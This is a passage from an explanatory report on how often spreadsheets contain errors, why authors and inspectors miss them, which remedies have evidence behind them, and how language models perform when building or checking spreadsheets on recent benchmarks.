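None of these surveys counts the small programs that staff now build with AI. They count an employee who asks a chatbot to reword an email the same as one who asks it for a script that then prepares the monthly accounts. Gillespie and colleagues come closest by asking about types of tool. Of the employees who used AI, 73 percent used general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, and 18 percent used specialised ones for jobs such as forecasting or automating a workflow. Neither figure shows how many people ended up with a program that they or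 their colleagues still run.

### Unapproved, unknown and unlisted

Unapproved tools are not always secret. In an August 2025 survey of 1,003 employed American adults by the news site Cybernews, reported by MarketingProfs, 59 percent used AI tools their employer had not approved, but 57 percent said their direct manager knew and supported it. The software company Atlassian found that about three in four American knowledge workers spoke openly about their AI use with managers and colleagues.

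Atlassian also ran an experiment that suggests why the others keep quiet about using AI. It asked almost 1,000 knowledge workers to judge an imaginary colleague. When the colleague had disclosed using AI, the workers were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend them for a prominent project, even though the work was identical.

Staff may also not know whether their tools are approved. Fortune (2026) reports a survey by the software company WalkMe in which 34 percent of workers did not know which AI tools their employer had approved. If that is typical, some of the answers in any survey about "unapproved" tools are guesses.

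Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology came closer to measuring what organisations overlook by comparing official purchases with actual use. According to Fortune (2025), they found that 40 percent of companies had bought official subscriptions to AI language models, while employees in more than 90 percent regularly used personal AI tools for work. At least 30 percent of companies must therefore have had both, so buying an official tool did not always end private use. The study drew on interviews with people from 52 organisations, a survey of 153 senior leaders and a review of more than 300 public AI projects. It counted companies with any unofficial use, regardless of how many employees were involved.

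None of these studies directly measures what share of the tools in use an organisation's inventory leaves out. That would require searching the organisation's servers, computers and mailboxes, interviewing its staff, and comparing the tools found with the inventory. The nearest figure comes from the Malawian water utility, where 73 percent of respondents did not catalogue their spreadsheets, and the rest mostly recorded only a date or the creator's name.

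Researchers have found tens of thousands of spreadsheets in a single department, and in one organisation in 1991 nearly half of the non-trivial spreadsheets were important. It is a plausible inference that most important spreadsheets are missing from official lists, because anyone keeping a complete list at the food wholesaler would have had to assess at least 600 new files every month. Applying the 1991 figure of 46 percent to the wholesaler's 57,446 files would give about 26,000 important spreadsheets. That is far too many, because Gable, Yap and Eng excluded trivial spreadsheets from their figure, and twelve monthly copies of a workbook are really one tool.

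## How often spreadsheets are wrong

Researchers have been measuring how often spreadsheets are wrong since the 1980s. Panko concludes from their work that only a few cells in a hundred contain an error, but that a large spreadsheet very probably has at least one wrong final result. Three researchers at Dartmouth College who audited working spreadsheets agree that errors are common. But they found lower rates than Panko reports, and many of the errors did not affect the results.

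### From one cell to the final result

Panko starts from general research on human error, which finds that people usually get between 1 and 5 percent of the steps wrong in simple but nontrivial tasks, such as calculating a figure or writing a line of code. In four large collections of industrial code inspections, about 10,000 inspections in all, the average error rate ranged from 1.9 to 3.7 percent of lines. Writing a formula is a similar task, so Panko expects a similar cell error rate, meaning the share of cells that contain an original error. The rate excludes cells that are wrong only because they use another wrong cell.

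A few percent sounds tolerable, but a final result usually depends on many cells. Suppose each cell has a chance e of containing an error, so that its chance of being right is 1 − e. If errors occur independently, the chance that two cells are both right is (1 − e) × (1 − e), and the chance that n cells are all right is (1 − e)^n. The chance that at least one of the n cells is wrong is therefore:

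P = 1 − (1 − e)^n

The total in the training officer's course budget depends on five cells, counting its own. At an error rate of 1 percent, P is 1 − 0.99^5, or about 5 percent. The chance grows quickly with more cells:

| Cell error rate (e) | 14 cells | 25 cells | 100 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 5% | 10% | 33% |
| 1% | 13% | 22% | 63% |
| 3.9% | 43% | 63% | 98% |

The 3.9 percent is the average from laboratory experiments, and the 0.4 percent comes from an audit of British tax spreadsheets. Half of the Enron spreadsheets with formulas had 14 distinct formulas or fewer, while the average was 100. Panko's conclusion that a result is almost certainly wrong therefore applies to large spreadsheets, and a typical spreadsheet has a fair chance of being right.

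Professional programmers make errors about as often as people who build spreadsheets, but they then remove most of them. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2010) reports that software companies typically spend 30 to 40 percent of their development effort on testing and inspection. This reduces the share of lines with errors from 2 to 5 percent down to 0.1 or 0.2 percent by the time they ship a program. People who build spreadsheets rarely test them that thoroughly. Even if only 0.2 percent of cells were wrong, a result that depended on 100 cells would have an 18 percent chance of including a wrong one.

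The formula assumes that errors occur independently and at the same rate everywhere, which is not true of real spreadsheets. For example, copies of one formula are usually all correct or all wrong, so Panko (2008), in *Thinking is Bad*, counts only "root" formulas, the ones that somebody wrote rather than copied.

Errors also cluster in certain workbooks. Suppose a company's spreadsheets have 100 cells each, and half of them have no errors while the other half have a cell error rate of 2 percent. At the average rate of 1 percent, the formula gives a 63 percent chance that a spreadsheet contains an error. Only 43 percent would contain one, because 87 percent of the second half would have an error and none of the first half would.

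A wrong cell does not always make the final result wrong either. For example, a formula may refer to the wrong cell but still give the right answer because both cells hold the same number. People are also more likely to notice a mistake that makes the main total look absurd, so the cells behind that total are probably more accurate than the average cell. All of these departures make P an overestimate of how often the final result is wrong.

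### Experiments with a known answer

In laboratory experiments, researchers describe a problem in words and ask people to build a spreadsheet that solves it. Aurigemma and Panko describe one that asked business students to project two years of income for a company that made microwave slow cookers. The problem has only one correct solution, so the researcher can find every error, which is impossible with a spreadsheet from a real office. Panko summarises 14 such studies, in which 967 people worked alone on various tasks. The average cell error rate was 3.9 percent.

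An earlier summary by Panko lists the individual experiments, which had about a thousand participants in all. Most of the spreadsheets had only 25 to 50 cells, yet 51 percent of them all contained errors. In one experiment, 86 percent of the people working alone produced a wrong spreadsheet, with a cell error rate of 4.6 percent. Of the groups of three given the same task, 27 percent produced a wrong spreadsheet, with a cell error rate of 1.0 percent. These results fit the formula quite well if the spreadsheet has 36 cells, which gives 82 percent at the higher rate and 30 percent at the lower one, though 36 was chosen because it fits best.

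Panko also reports that experience made little difference. In an experiment by Panko and Sprague, undergraduates had a cell error rate of 2.2 percent, and business students with at least 250 hours of spreadsheet development had a rate of 1.1 percent. The shares of spreadsheets with an error were 35 and 24 percent. Panko says the differences were not statistically significant, but the experienced group had only 17 people, and with a group that small even a real halving of the error rate could easily fail to reach significance.

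Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008), in *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors*, warn against applying laboratory error rates to working spreadsheets. They note that a laboratory spreadsheet is typically small, built quickly by one person and rarely used again. Several people may develop an office spreadsheet over months and use it repeatedly, which gives them chances to find mistakes and to make new ones. Some experiments also counted errors before people could correct them, and these produced the highest rates, up to 21 percent of cells. Powell and colleagues compare this with counting every wrong keystroke in a document, including those the typist later corrects.

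### Audits of working spreadsheets

Field audits avoid the artificial setting, but the auditor does not know how many errors there are to find. Panko combines six sources covering 85 spreadsheets, most of them from firms that check spreadsheets commercially. Inspecting each spreadsheet took several days, and 94 percent contained errors.

An earlier table by Panko gives a very different figure, with errors in 24 percent of 367 spreadsheets. Almost three-quarters of these spreadsheets came from one audit by the British tax authority, which found errors in 11 percent of 273. That audit reported only errors large enough to increase the tax due, so it left out mistakes that didn't affect the tax or led to overpayment. Panko later dropped the older audits because their methods probably missed most errors.

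The audits also used different definitions of an error:

| Audit | Spreadsheets | Share with errors | What the auditors counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davies and Ikin, 1987 | 19 | 21% | Serious errors |
| British tax authority, 1992 | 273 | 11% | Errors that increased the tax due |
| Coopers & Lybrand, 1997 | 23 | 91% | Results wrong by at least 5% |
| KPMG, 1997 | 22 | 91% | "Major" errors |
| Lawrence and Lee, 2004 | 30 | 100% | Questions raised about a first version |

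Davies and Ikin's audit shows most clearly how much the error rate depends on what counts as an error. Of their 19 spreadsheets, four had major errors and five had no errors at all. The other ten presumably had minor ones, so the error rate is 21 percent if only major errors count and 74 percent if minor ones do too.

Differing definitions of an error don't fully explain why the rates vary, because the two accounting firms counted only large errors and still found them in nine spreadsheets out of ten. The choice of spreadsheets must matter too. Clients who pay for a commercial check probably do so for large models that worry them. The tax official who reported the 11 percent later found errors in six of seven spreadsheets, using the same definition both times, according to Panko's notes.

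Powell and colleagues object most strongly to another of Panko's averages, a cell error rate of 5.2 percent across 43 audited spreadsheets. Thirty of these came from Lawrence and Lee, who reported that auditors had raised "issues" with 6.9 percent of the distinct formulas in the first version of each model. An issue is a question for the developer and may not turn out to be an error. The developers also revised each model six times on average before it was finished. Without these 30 spreadsheets, the average falls to 1.3 percent across only 13 spreadsheets.

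The same correction changes the 94 percent figure much less. Removing Lawrence and Lee's models from Panko's 85 spreadsheets leaves 55, of which 50 (91 percent) had errors.

### Kinds of error

In 1996 Panko and Halverson published a classification of spreadsheet errors that many later researchers used. They separated quantitative errors, which make a result wrong now, from qualitative errors, which leave today's result right but make a wrong one more likely later. They divided quantitative errors into mechanical, logic and omission errors. The course budget can illustrate each kind:

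- **Mechanical error:** The officer means to add the room hire in B4 to the cost of the lunches, but clicks on B1, the number of people. The total comes to £270 instead of £740.
- **Logic error:** The £740 includes 20 percent tax, and the officer wants the figure without it. Subtracting 20 percent gives £592, but the correct method is to divide by 1.2, which gives £616.67.
- **Omission error:** The officer forgets the trainer's fee. Every formula is correct, and nothing on the sheet shows that a cost is missing.
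- **Qualitative error:** The officer writes =B1*8 for the lunches instead of =B1*B2. The answer is right until the price in B2 changes to £9, and then the total does not change with it. Putting a number into a formula in this way is known as hard-coding.

Panko reports that in one of his experiments with Halverson, 45 percent of the errors were logic errors, 31 percent were omissions and 23 percent were mechanical. These shares depend on the task. Panko and Sprague asked people to work out the cost of building two walls, each of which took a crew of two three eight-hour days, or 48 hours of labour. Many participants left out the crew size, the number of days or the hours per day, so 53 percent of the errors were omissions and only 3 percent were mechanical.

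The categories worked well in the laboratory. *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2008) reports that two researchers independently found the same 209 quantitative errors in one experiment. They disagreed about how to classify only one mistake, which three participants had made by adding expenses to revenue instead of subtracting them. One researcher thought the participants had misunderstood the calculation, and the other thought they had pressed the wrong key.

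Auditors normally cannot be sure what caused an error in a finished office spreadsheet. Powell and colleagues point out that a wrong financial formula could come from a typing mistake, a poor grasp of finance, a misunderstood Excel function or a forgotten factor, and the auditor would see the same wrong cell in each case. They therefore argue that auditors should classify errors by what is visible in the spreadsheet, such as a reference to the wrong cell.

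Panko's 2008 revision borrows its categories from general research on human error. A mistake is a wrong plan, such as subtracting 20 percent from a tax-inclusive price to remove a 20 percent tax. A slip is a failure of hand or eye in carrying out a correct plan, such as clicking on the wrong cell, and a lapse is a failure of memory in carrying one out. In one experiment with 82 participants, the old scheme classed 41 percent of all errors as mechanical. The new scheme divides these into slips (19 percent of all errors) and lapses (22 percent). Many of the lapses occurred when people had to keep track of unit costs for two different years.

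The revision also separates errors from violations, which are breaches of a rule such as the organisation's policy on testing. Panko thinks people deserve blame for violations but not for errors, which everybody makes. The revision covers the whole life of a spreadsheet, including mistakes by people who use it after it is finished. The original scheme had no category for a user typing a number over a formula.

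This makes the classification more useful for thinking about prevention, but it does not answer Powell and colleagues' objection. An auditor looking at a wrong number is even less likely to be able to tell a slip from a lapse than a mechanical error from a logic error. Panko accepts that nearly all the evidence comes from examining finished spreadsheets.

### The Dartmouth audits

For *Errors in Operational Spreadsheets*, Powell, Baker and Lawson (2009) audited 50 spreadsheets using a published procedure. They collected the spreadsheets from companies, a college, a state agency, business school contacts and software companies' websites. They asked for important spreadsheets that had been in use for some time, and left out very small ones and some with complex macros. The auditors were students and recent graduates with several years' experience of Excel and about ten hours' training. They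 ran two checking programs on each workbook, reviewed the remaining formulas, and changed inputs to see whether the results responded sensibly.

They counted errors in two ways. The wide definition included risky practices such as hard-coding, and the narrow one included only wrong results.

| | Wide definition | Narrow definition |
|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets with at least one error | 94% | 86% |
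| Separate errors | 483 | 281 |
| Formula cells affected | 4,855 | 2,353 |
| Share of the 270,722 formula cells | 1.79% | 0.87% |
| Highest rate in one spreadsheet | 28% | 17% |

Error rates varied widely between spreadsheets. By the narrow definition, 68 percent of spreadsheets had a rate below 2 percent, while a few had much higher rates. This clustering makes the formula overstate how many spreadsheets contain errors, and it suggests that skill and working habits affect the error rate.

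These rates are not directly comparable with the laboratory rates. Panko and Halverson counted an error once, in the cell where it first occurred, even if someone copied it into other cells. Powell and colleagues counted every affected cell, and their 483 errors affected about ten cells each on average. Their total of 270,722 formula cells also includes copies. These figures therefore don't show what share of the distinct formulas was wrong, which is needed to calculate P.

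Aurigemma and Panko argue that the Dartmouth audits missed many errors. The auditors spent an average of 3.25 hours on each spreadsheet, including the time to run the software and record the results. The spreadsheets had an average of 5,400 formula cells, though many were copies, and people inspecting program code miss many more errors when they check more than 100 to 200 lines an hour. The auditors also could not ask the people who built the spreadsheets what they were meant to do.

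The figures for omission errors support this criticism. Omissions made up 31 percent of the errors in Panko and Halverson's experiment but only 2.7 percent in the Dartmouth audit. Powell and colleagues defined an omission as a formula that refers to a blank cell, whereas Panko and Halverson meant anything missing from the model. An auditor who has only the workbook is unlikely to discover that the trainer's fee was left out.

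Powell and colleagues acknowledge that their figures are almost certainly too low, because they counted suspicious formulas as correct when they were unsure and could not check most of the input data.

### How many errors changed the answer

In *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets*, Powell, Lawson and Baker (2008) then studied how the errors affected results. Five organisations each supplied five spreadsheets and access to their developers. Two researchers audited each spreadsheet independently and discussed every suspicious cell with its developer. They then corrected the confirmed errors and recorded how much the most important affected cell changed.

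The audits raised 381 issues, of which 117 turned out to be errors. Correcting 47 of these errors changed no numbers, often because the right cell and the wrong cell held the same value. The other 70 errors did affect numbers, and they were in 11 of the 25 spreadsheets (44 percent). Nine spreadsheets had no errors.

Leaving aside four errors for which no percentage could be calculated, 47 of the errors that had an effect changed the result by less than 10 percent and 19 changed it by more, including four that changed it by over 100 percent. The largest error in money terms was more than $110 million.

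*In Pursuit of Spreadsheet Excellence* (2008) adds up the largest error in each spreadsheet and gets a total of more than $259 million. This is the amount by which those cells were wrong, and nobody has shown that the organisations lost that much money. A large error can be in a part of the spreadsheet that nobody uses any more.

Quality varied as much as it had in the earlier audit. Two spreadsheets from one organisation accounted for 66 of the 117 errors, while two others from the same organisation had none. All five from a small consulting company had no errors. *In Pursuit of Spreadsheet Excellence* suggests that this company must have had a serious process for building and testing spreadsheets, but the researchers had no direct evidence of one.

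The amount at stake did not seem to explain the differences. One of the best spreadsheets scheduled nurses and doctors at a medical practice, where a mistake would at worst have given somebody a bad run of shifts. The spreadsheets that a major financial firm used to calculate tax liabilities in the billions were very complex and prone to errors. This was the researchers' impression, and they did not measure risk. If it is right, an organisation cannot assume that its staff have taken the most care over its most important spreadsheets.

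Developers were often unconcerned about the errors. Some had known that a formula "wasn't quite right" but kept it because it gave the right answer, and others said the result was close enough. Powell and colleagues suggest that developers correct the errors that affect important results and leave the rest, which would explain why so many of the remaining errors were harmless. They conclude that devastating errors are rare but call this a hypothesis for further research.

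The study may understate the problem, especially for spreadsheets that organisations have lost track of. The researchers asked each volunteer for a spreadsheet that they understood well and had built within the past year, which excluded workbooks inherited from previous post-holders. People who feared what an audit might find could also decline to take part. In addition, an error that has no effect on the day of the audit can have one later. If a formula refers to the wrong one of two cells that both contain 4 percent, its result becomes wrong once the two values differ. The costly mistake in the currency-hedging spreadsheet was also intermittent.

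### From a wrong number to a wrong decision

A spreadsheet error causes harm only if somebody acts on it. For *Spreadsheet Errors and Decision Making* (2005), Caulkins, Morrison and Weidemann interviewed 45 executives, managers and analysts in businesses, government and non-profit organisations. All but one had come across spreadsheet errors, and most could describe cases that led to losses or bad decisions. One large non-profit calculated its investment returns with a faulty worksheet for several years, which affected contracts worth about $10 million.

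Of the 44 people whose answers the researchers could classify, 25 were strongly concerned about spreadsheet errors. Nine of the others did not use spreadsheets directly for important decisions. The remaining ten did, and knew that their spreadsheets contained errors, but were not particularly worried.

The interviews suggest why they were not. Many spreadsheets supplied background information, such as the size of a budget, and did not recommend a course of action. Managers combined the figures with their own knowledge. One financial executive described quantitative analysis as "the first 75% of a decision". Some decisions also had no single moment at which a wrong figure could have decided the outcome, because a manager might support a project in many small ways over several years.

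This protection disappears when nobody reviews a spreadsheet's output before it takes effect. At a health insurance firm, a database began to record prescription pills in different units, but nobody updated the spreadsheet that used the data, so it automatically triggered reimbursements that were too high. Small errors can also do damage when an opponent is looking for them. During a political fight over a budget, one respondent noticed that the other side's categories did not quite add up to its total, and used this to discredit the rest of its analysis.

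Caulkins and colleagues recruited people mainly through personal contacts, mostly in one region, so their percentages do not describe managers in general. More seriously, managers can report only the errors that somebody discovered. A manager who recalls no bad decision may have made one without learning that the figures were wrong.

### How far the two sides disagree

*Do Spreadsheet Errors Lead to Bad Decisions?*, the published version of these interviews, notes that Powell and colleagues criticised earlier work but arrived at the same overall figure, 94 percent. The match is partly a coincidence, because the Dartmouth figure includes bad practices that had not yet produced a wrong result, and 86 percent is the fairer comparison. Both sides still agree that most sizeable, important spreadsheets contain at least one error. Neither figure applies to all the files on a server, since both come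 from spreadsheets that somebody thought worth auditing.

Studies disagree more about the cell error rate. Aurigemma and Panko write that the rate in working spreadsheets is almost as high as when the spreadsheets are first built, which would mean that later use and checking remove few errors. The Dartmouth rates of 0.87 and 1.79 percent, and the corrected average of 1.3 percent, suggest that people do remove a good many. However, the figures would be the same if the auditors had missed half of the errors. Aurigemma and Panko propose that several people fully inspect the same working spreadsheets, which would help to settle this. For now, about 1 percent is a reasonable lower estimate for working spreadsheets, and the laboratory rate of 3.9 percent is a better guide to new, untested ones.

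The evidence on how much errors matter favours Powell and colleagues, and Panko nearly agrees with them. Panko and Halverson suspected in 1996 that many errors were too small to matter or still led to the right decision. Panko reports that field audits have found that significant errors are very widespread, but that only about 5 percent of spreadsheets have "show stopper" errors. This figure is rough, but far below 94 percent. The formula for P cannot give a better estimate because it covers only the chance that an error exists, not the size of the error.

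Even if only 5 percent of spreadsheets have a disastrous error, that is a lot for an organisation that depends on many of them. Gable, Yap and Eng found roughly 185 important spreadsheets in one organisation. At that rate, about nine would have a disastrous error, and the organisation would have to check all 185 to find them.

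## Why spreadsheet errors go unnoticed

People who build spreadsheets rarely see a reason to check them thoroughly. Even people who check a spreadsheet cell by cell miss about four errors in ten.

### Why authors trust their own work

Panko and Featherman asked people who had built a spreadsheet in an experiment how likely they were to have made an error. The median answer was 10 percent and the average 18 percent, but 86 percent of them had made one. Panko adds that the researchers later discussed the experiment in class and asked who thought they were among the successful 14 percent. Well over half raised their hands, even though they had just heard how rare success was.

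These were students, and professionals may judge their own work more accurately. But surveys and audits of working spreadsheets have also found creators who were confident in work that contained errors, and psychologists have found overconfidence among experts in many fields.

Panko attributes this to people remembering only the errors they notice. Someone building a budget sees an odd total, finds a wrong reference and corrects it, and remembers catching that error but has no memory of the ones they missed. They have fixed every error they know of, which feels much like having fixed them all. The same thing happens outside computing. Researchers who wanted to study how often drivers hit the wrong pedal feared it would be too rare to measure, but found that it happened about once an hour.

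Panko also draws on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who distinguishes fast, automatic thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. In one of his examples, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. About half of people immediately answer that the ball costs ten cents. It costs five cents, because a ten-cent ball would mean a $1.10 bat and a total of $1.20. People who answer ten cents have solved an easier problem, subtracting a dollar from $1.10, with no warning that they switched problems. A training officer who removes a 20 percent tax by subtracting 20 percent makes a similar substitution, and rereading the formula will probably bring the same easy answer to mind.

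Deliberate checking helps. In a 1984 study of people solving statistical problems, Allwood found that they caught many errors by pausing to review their work, even when nothing had seemed wrong. But they detected and corrected only about half of their logical errors.

Spreadsheet authors also tend to judge a spreadsheet by the effort they put into it. In an unpublished study that Panko describes, developers said they did not see how their spreadsheets could contain errors after spending so much time testing them. When the researcher asked whether testing had taken 20 to 40 percent of their time, they typically replied that this would be crazy. Some programmers now keep detailed records of their own errors and are usually shocked by the results, and spreadsheet authors could do the same.

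Overconfidence does not account for every error that stays in a spreadsheet, since some developers in the Dartmouth audits had knowingly left errors in.

### How many errors an inspector finds

To measure how well people find errors, researchers plant known errors in a spreadsheet and count how many an inspector reports. Across nine such experiments, with more than 1,000 participants in total, Panko calculates an average detection rate of 60 percent. These are the rates Panko gives for comparable work:

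| What people checked | Share of errors found |
|---|---|
| Text with simple spelling errors | 81% |
| Text with more complex spelling errors | 66% |
| Spreadsheets, one inspector | 60% |
| Program code, one inspector | 20–40% |
| Program code, a team | 60–80% |

Detection rates vary widely around the average, depending on the error. In 2004 Anderson planted 14 errors of varying difficulty and asked experienced spreadsheet developers to find them. Each of the seven hardest errors was found by fewer than 40 percent of the participants, and three of these by fewer than 10 percent. More than 40 percent missed even the simplest errors, and nobody found all 14.

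In Panko's own inspection experiment, participants found nearly 90 percent of typing and pointing mistakes in short formulas, but a far smaller share of logic errors, omissions, and mechanical errors in long formulas. Omissions are hard to find because, as with the missing trainer's fee, nothing on the sheet points to them. The errors that remain after inspection are therefore mostly the difficult ones.

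Knowing a spreadsheet's subject seems to help people find errors more than knowing Excel does. *An auditing protocol for spreadsheet models* (Powell, Baker and Lawson, 2008) reviews an experiment by Galletta and colleagues in which people with accounting expertise found more errors in six simple spreadsheets. People with spreadsheet expertise worked faster but did not find more. In a later experiment by the same group, participants who could see the formulas did no better than those who saw only the numbers.

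It is unclear whether office workers do better or worse than these rates. They may know the business and care about the result, but their spreadsheets are usually larger and more complex. Participants in an experiment also know there are errors to find, whereas a manager checking a colleague's forecast may expect none.

### What a second inspection adds

Suppose a spreadsheet contains 10 errors, and an inspector has a 60 percent chance of finding each one. On average the inspector finds six and leaves four. The chance of finding all ten is 0.6^10, or about 0.6 percent. If a second inspector works independently and is equally good, that person finds 60 percent of the remaining four and leaves 1.6. In general, if N is the number of errors and d the detection rate, k independent inspections leave:

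N × (1 − d)^k

This assumes that all errors are equally hard to find, which Anderson's results contradict. Suppose instead that five of the errors are easy, with a 90 percent chance of detection, and five are hard, with a 30 percent chance. The average is still 60 percent, but further inspections achieve less:

| Inspections | Errors left if all are equally hard | Errors left if half are easy and half hard |
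|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.7 |

People inspecting the same spreadsheet seem to miss many of the same errors. In an experiment that Panko published in 1999, people working alone found 63 percent of the errors. If their blind spots were unrelated, three such people would together find 1 − 0.37^3, or 95 percent, but teams of three found 83 percent. According to Powell and colleagues, the groups mostly pooled what their members had already found, so discussion added little. The extra people helped most with the hardest errors, since one person would usually find an easy error anyway.

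Inspectors in the same office may share even more blind spots. Two colleagues who learned the same incorrect tax rule will both accept a formula that uses it. The second inspector may also read less carefully after hearing that the first found no errors. An author rechecking their own work is the least independent inspector.

If two inspectors report separately, an organisation can estimate how many errors they both missed. Suppose one reports six errors and the other five, with three on both lists. The second inspector found half of the first one's errors, which suggests a detection rate of about half. If the second inspector's five errors are about half of the total, there are about ten. Together the two found eight, so about two remain. If both tend to miss the same hard errors, the true number is higher. Panko notes that none of the audits of working spreadsheets collected separate reports,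 so nobody could make this estimate for them.

Software companies have a formal procedure for team inspection, which Fagan published in 1976. Three to eight people first go through a section of code together to understand what each part is for. Each person then searches alone for errors at about 100 lines an hour, for no more than about an hour because the work is tiring. The team then combines its findings and lists the errors to correct. Later tests have to find the 20 to 40 percent of errors that the inspection misses.

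Inspecting one workbook takes moderate effort. The average Enron workbook with formulas has 100 distinct ones. If each takes as long to check as a line of code, a team of three would need about three person-hours in total, plus meetings. At that rate, inspecting the 185 or so important spreadsheets that Gable, Yap and Eng found in one organisation would take about 555 person-hours, or 15 working weeks for one person. The organisation would have to repeat some of the inspection whenever a workbook changed.

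### Which of the usual remedies work

The most common check is to look over the results to see whether they seem reasonable. Panko compares this to drinking whiskey for a cold, which is popular but does not cure it. People who spot a few errors this way feel that they are good at finding them, and people who spot none conclude that there are none. Two studies that Panko cites found that people are not very good at recognising wrong numbers. Someone glancing at the course budget would notice a total of £270, because the room alone costs £500, but would not notice £592 in place of £616.67. The check is quick and worth doing, but a spreadsheet that passes it still needs other checks.

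Cell protection locks formulas so that users can change only the input cells. This stops people typing numbers over formulas, which a survey at an Australian mining company found in about 30 percent of its spreadsheets. Yet at most half of all spreadsheets have protected cells. The lack of an experiment matters little, because protection prevents overwriting by design. However, it also locks formulas that are already wrong.

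Staff can also type the data twice, in separate areas, and have the spreadsheet highlight any differences, since few people make the same typing mistake twice in the same place. But mistyped numbers have been quite rare in experiments, so this check probably helps most where staff retype a lot of data every month.

Experts often recommend practices such as planning the spreadsheet first, dividing it into modules and keeping all the inputs in one section. Panko wrote in 2000 that researchers had not tested the published methods experimentally, and that experiments aimed at reducing errors had struggled to produce statistically significant results. In Panko's own unpublished comparison, spreadsheets with a separate section for assumptions had almost the same error rate as those without. Such a section may make inspection harder, because the reader has to look elsewhere for the numbers in each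 formula. But Powell and colleagues cite an experiment by Janvrin and Morrison in which a structured design method did reduce errors. The evidence is mixed and mostly concerns new spreadsheets, in which hard-coding has not yet had time to cause wrong results.

Powell and colleagues expected to find many errors by changing the inputs and seeing how the results changed. In working spreadsheets they often could not do this, because they could not tell the inputs and outputs from the other numbers. The method found relatively few errors.

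Error-finding software comes in two main forms. One kind draws a map that marks each cell as a label, a number, an original formula or a copy, so a number typed into a column of formulas stands out. The other kind flags risky cells, such as formulas that refer to blank cells. Test results have varied widely. The best of the five tools that Nixon and O'Hara compared identified over 80 percent of the planted errors, but the person operating the tools knew where the errors were. The programs in Anderson's study caught 27 percent. Aurigemma and Panko tested such software on errors that developers had really made and also found it ineffective, though their testers did not use the maps.

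Software can scan a huge workbook in minutes and show an inspector where to look first, but it cannot detect that a cost, such as the trainer's fee, has been left out. Few people use such software. In a survey by Powell and colleagues, fewer than 10 percent of Excel experts did.

Team inspection is therefore the remedy with the best experimental support. In 2000, Panko considered it the only one, and later evidence on software and design rules has done little to change that.

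### Spreadsheets that language models write

A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that can write formulas and code on request. An agent is a language model that works in steps, opening files and running commands until the task is finished.

Early tests of AI models on spreadsheets used small tasks. *SpreadsheetBench*, by Ma, Zhang and colleagues, contains 912 questions that people had asked on online Excel forums. In 2025 Thorne published another test, FLARE. According to *A Compact Formula-Aware Spreadsheet Abstraction for Large Language Models* (2026), it showed that models handled straightforward tasks well but were unreliable on complex ones with several steps. Agents now score highly on the forum questions. Sigurðarson (2026), in *An agent with a spreadsheet engine beats one without*, reports that the software company GRID scored 91.25 percent on a verified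 set of 400, using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.

Newer tests come closer to office work. *MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on building whole finance workbooks, such as a model for a company takeover. *MBABench-2.0* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) has 101 new tasks of this kind, the longest of which would take an experienced modeller an estimated 33 hours. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) includes 100 workbooks in which financial experts planted errors for models to find and repair. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) uses 70 questions that professionals wrote about workbooks and data files.

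| Test | Date of scores | Task | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SpreadsheetBench 2* | March 2026 | Repair a workbook with planted errors | 12% fully repaired (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Yen and colleagues | Up to August 2026 | Build a finance workbook | 92.4 out of 100 on easy tasks (Claude Code), 72.6 on medium-hard ones (Codex) |
| Garre and colleagues | September 2026 | Answer a question about a workbook | 38.3% fully correct (Gemini 4 Argon) |
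| Poeltl and colleagues | October 2026 | Build a finance workbook to professional standards | 16% passed |

The percentages are low partly because the scoring is strict. In the repair test, one wrong cell anywhere in the workbook means failure. Garre and colleagues also chose tasks that models had already failed to do for the professionals, so models would probably do better on an average office question. The models are improving quickly. Gemini 4 Argon scored 28 points higher on these questions than Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the models in the repair test, so the scores from March are probably out of date.

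Strict scoring does not fully explain the low scores. On tasks of medium difficulty or harder, Poeltl and colleagues found numerical accuracy below 60 percent even before they considered layout or clarity. Most errors came from misread instructions or poor professional judgement. One agent, for example, paid staff their full monthly salary twice a month.

### Language models as inspectors

In the repair test, Claude Opus 4.6 got about half of the cells that needed changing right. The share of errors it found may differ, because one wrong formula can spoil hundreds of cells. It did best where a number had the wrong sign, with 87 percent of those cells correct, and worst on formulas that displayed an error message such as #REF!, with 18 percent. These errors are easy to see, but repairing them means working out what the broken formula used to refer to. According to an analysis of its failures,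 most came from inspecting too little of the workbook or changing the wrong cells.

Models do better when they have an answer to compare with. Yen and colleagues planted errors in correct workbooks and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to grade them. It caught 31 of the 33 errors in accuracy and formulas, and its judgements of agents' work matched those of human experts in 92 percent of 408 cases. In one workbook, an agent had added up the wrong four quarters but got the expected value because the quarters were so similar. Comparing values alone would have missed the mistake, but the model detected it. However, the model had a reference solution, which a person inspecting a colleague's workbook normally lacks.

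False alarms are a further problem. *FinVerBench* (2026) tested whether models could tell financial statements with planted errors from correct ones. Claude Sonnet 4 identified all 62 faulty statements and flagged none of the 43 correct ones. Seven other runs labelled every statement faulty, so their perfect detection rate was useless. Their arithmetic was usually right, but they treated harmless gaps in simplified statements as accounting errors.

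Even a fairly good checker can raise far more false alarms than it finds errors. In a workbook with 1,000 distinct formulas, 10 of them wrong, a checker that finds 80 percent of errors but also flags 5 percent of correct formulas will flag 8 real errors and about 50 correct formulas. Somebody has to review all 58, and may well start dismissing them before reaching the last real error.

### Whether the kind of error changes

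Nobody seems to have given people and models the same spreadsheet task and classified their errors in the same way. Separate studies suggest that models make most of the kinds of errors people make, but that a larger share of the models' errors are of kinds that inspectors tend to miss.

AI models write wrong cell references even though they do not misclick. In one task from *SpreadsheetBench 2*, Claude Opus 4.6 filled gaps in a banking workbook with textbook formulas that did not match the workbook's rows, and only 4 percent of the cells were right. Omissions are also common. Garre and colleagues examined four failed answers, and all four left out something that was in the file. Asked for the codes that identify housebound patients in a clinical data set, GPT-6 Astra gave three of the eight. All three were correct, so nothing in the answer suggested that any were missing.

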